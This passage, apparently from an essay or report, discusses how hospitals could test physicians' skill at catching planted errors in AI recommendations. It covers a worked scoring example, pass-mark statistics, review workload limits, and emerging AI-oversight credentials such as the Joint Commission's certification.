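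Suppose a hospital tests its physicians on 100 cases, each with one AI recommendation. Of these recommendations, 80 are right and 20 contain planted errors. To pass, a physician must keep at least 72 of the right recommendations and reject at least 12 of the wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that physicians who reject a wrong recommendation always replace it with the right decision.

| Physician | Right advice kept (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Result |
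|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | Fail |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 20 | 20 | Fail |
| Rejects one in five at random | 64 | 4 | 68 | Fail |
| Distrusts the AI | 60 | 16 | 76 | Fail |
| Judges each case well | 76 | 14 | 90 | Pass |

The distrustful physician catches more errors than anyone except the physician who rejects everything, but also rejects 20 right recommendations while correcting 16 wrong ones. The physician who accepts everything would pass a test that required only 80 correct decisions, but both physicians would fail a test with separate pass marks for correcting wrong recommendations and accepting right ones.

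The pass marks must depend on the tool's accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time would produce 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones in 1,000. If the physician who passed reviewed them with the same rates of correction and error, the physician would correct 35 errors and introduce about 48, so patients would be better off with the AI alone. A test for that system would need a higher pass mark for keeping correct advice, and more cases to apply that mark fairly.

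Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a physician who accepts everything but too few to rank physicians precisely. If passing requires catching at least 12, a physician who catches 70% of errors in the long run has about an 11% chance of failing, and one who catches only 40% has about a 6% chance of passing. The hospital could offer a retest or use more cases for high-risk tools. It could also fail anyone who approves an obviously lethal error, such as a tenfold overdose, whatever their total.

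Asking physicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice would help to explain a poor score. Chanda and colleagues did this in a dermatology study and found that physicians adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. A physician who gives up right answers needs to learn when not to defer to the AI, while one who was wrong to begin with may need to learn more dermatology.

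The planted errors should resemble those the tool makes, including omissions, and the case must contain enough information to reveal them. Even then, the scores measure how physicians perform when they know they are being tested, which may be better than how they perform in routine practice.

### Training and the limits of attention

Training will not help much if a clinic gives a physician 30 minutes to review 60 drafts. It relies on individuals to overcome limits of attention that affect everyone, and it can give an employer an excuse to blame a physician who misses an error. Skill offers only partial protection, as the very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment showed.

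Supporters of training can reply that competence includes knowing when proper review has become impossible. If checking a draft properly takes 90 seconds, the physician with 60 drafts can check 20 in the time allowed. A competent physician would start with the drafts that could do the most harm, leave the remaining 40 unsigned and tell a manager that the workload is unsafe. A hospital could test this by giving physicians more outputs than they have time to check and failing those who sign everything, even if they happen to miss no errors.

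This reply works only if someone has the authority to act on the warning and the physician will not suffer for giving it. Many clinicians may not know whom to tell. Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. Patient Safety Learning says more than 70% of NHS trusts lack documented safety assurance for the AI tools they use.

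Clinicians may also fail to notice that their review has become superficial. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and Hayden's students could not reliably tell when the AI had misled them. Relying on each physician to recognise when review stops working would therefore be unwise. A hospital could set in advance a limit on how many AI outputs a clinician reviews per hour, based on how many errors its clinicians catch at different speeds, and train them to stop when they reach it.

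### Moves towards credentialing

Professional bodies are expanding AI education. In November 2025 the AMA decided to widen access to AI training for medical students, residents and practising physicians (Henry, 2025, *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*). In 2026 it introduced case-based continuing education on evaluating, implementing and overseeing AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges has published national competencies in *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. A certificate of completion shows that a physician has worked through a course, but it is much weaker evidence of competence in supervising AI than a score on detecting planted errors.

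The most concrete new credential is for organisations. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and education and training. Healthcare Dive reports that Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, was the first to earn it. The certification process took three weeks, although the system had already used its own governance framework for four years.

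The Joint Commission's certification does not validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Certifying a hospital also does not establish that any particular physician there can catch a wrong output. But it could support the training of individuals, since a physician who wants to report drift or stop using a tool needs an organisation that can respond.

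Specialty boards, which certify individual physicians, are at an earlier stage. *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, 2026) reports that the American Board of Radiology has hired a consulting firm to examine what AI means for certification. The firm began by interviewing board members and staff. *Design, Implementation, and Analysis of an Assessment and Accreditation Model* describes a precedent from a related field, a scheme for assessing individual health professionals' digital competence. Twelve experts reviewed the scheme's competency areas, but it does not focus on AI.

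Yang and colleagues' proposal to include AI oversight in clinical privileging would fit the evidence better than a single national certificate, because a hospital could test physicians on the tools they use and retest them after a major update.

The time required would limit how widely hospitals could do this. At one minute per case, the 100-case test takes 100 minutes. Testing 2,000 clinicians on one tool would take more than 3,300 hours, not including the time needed to write and check the cases. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could not repeat the test for every tool after every update. It would have to reserve the full test for tools whose errors could seriously harm patients, and for the clinicians who review those tools most.
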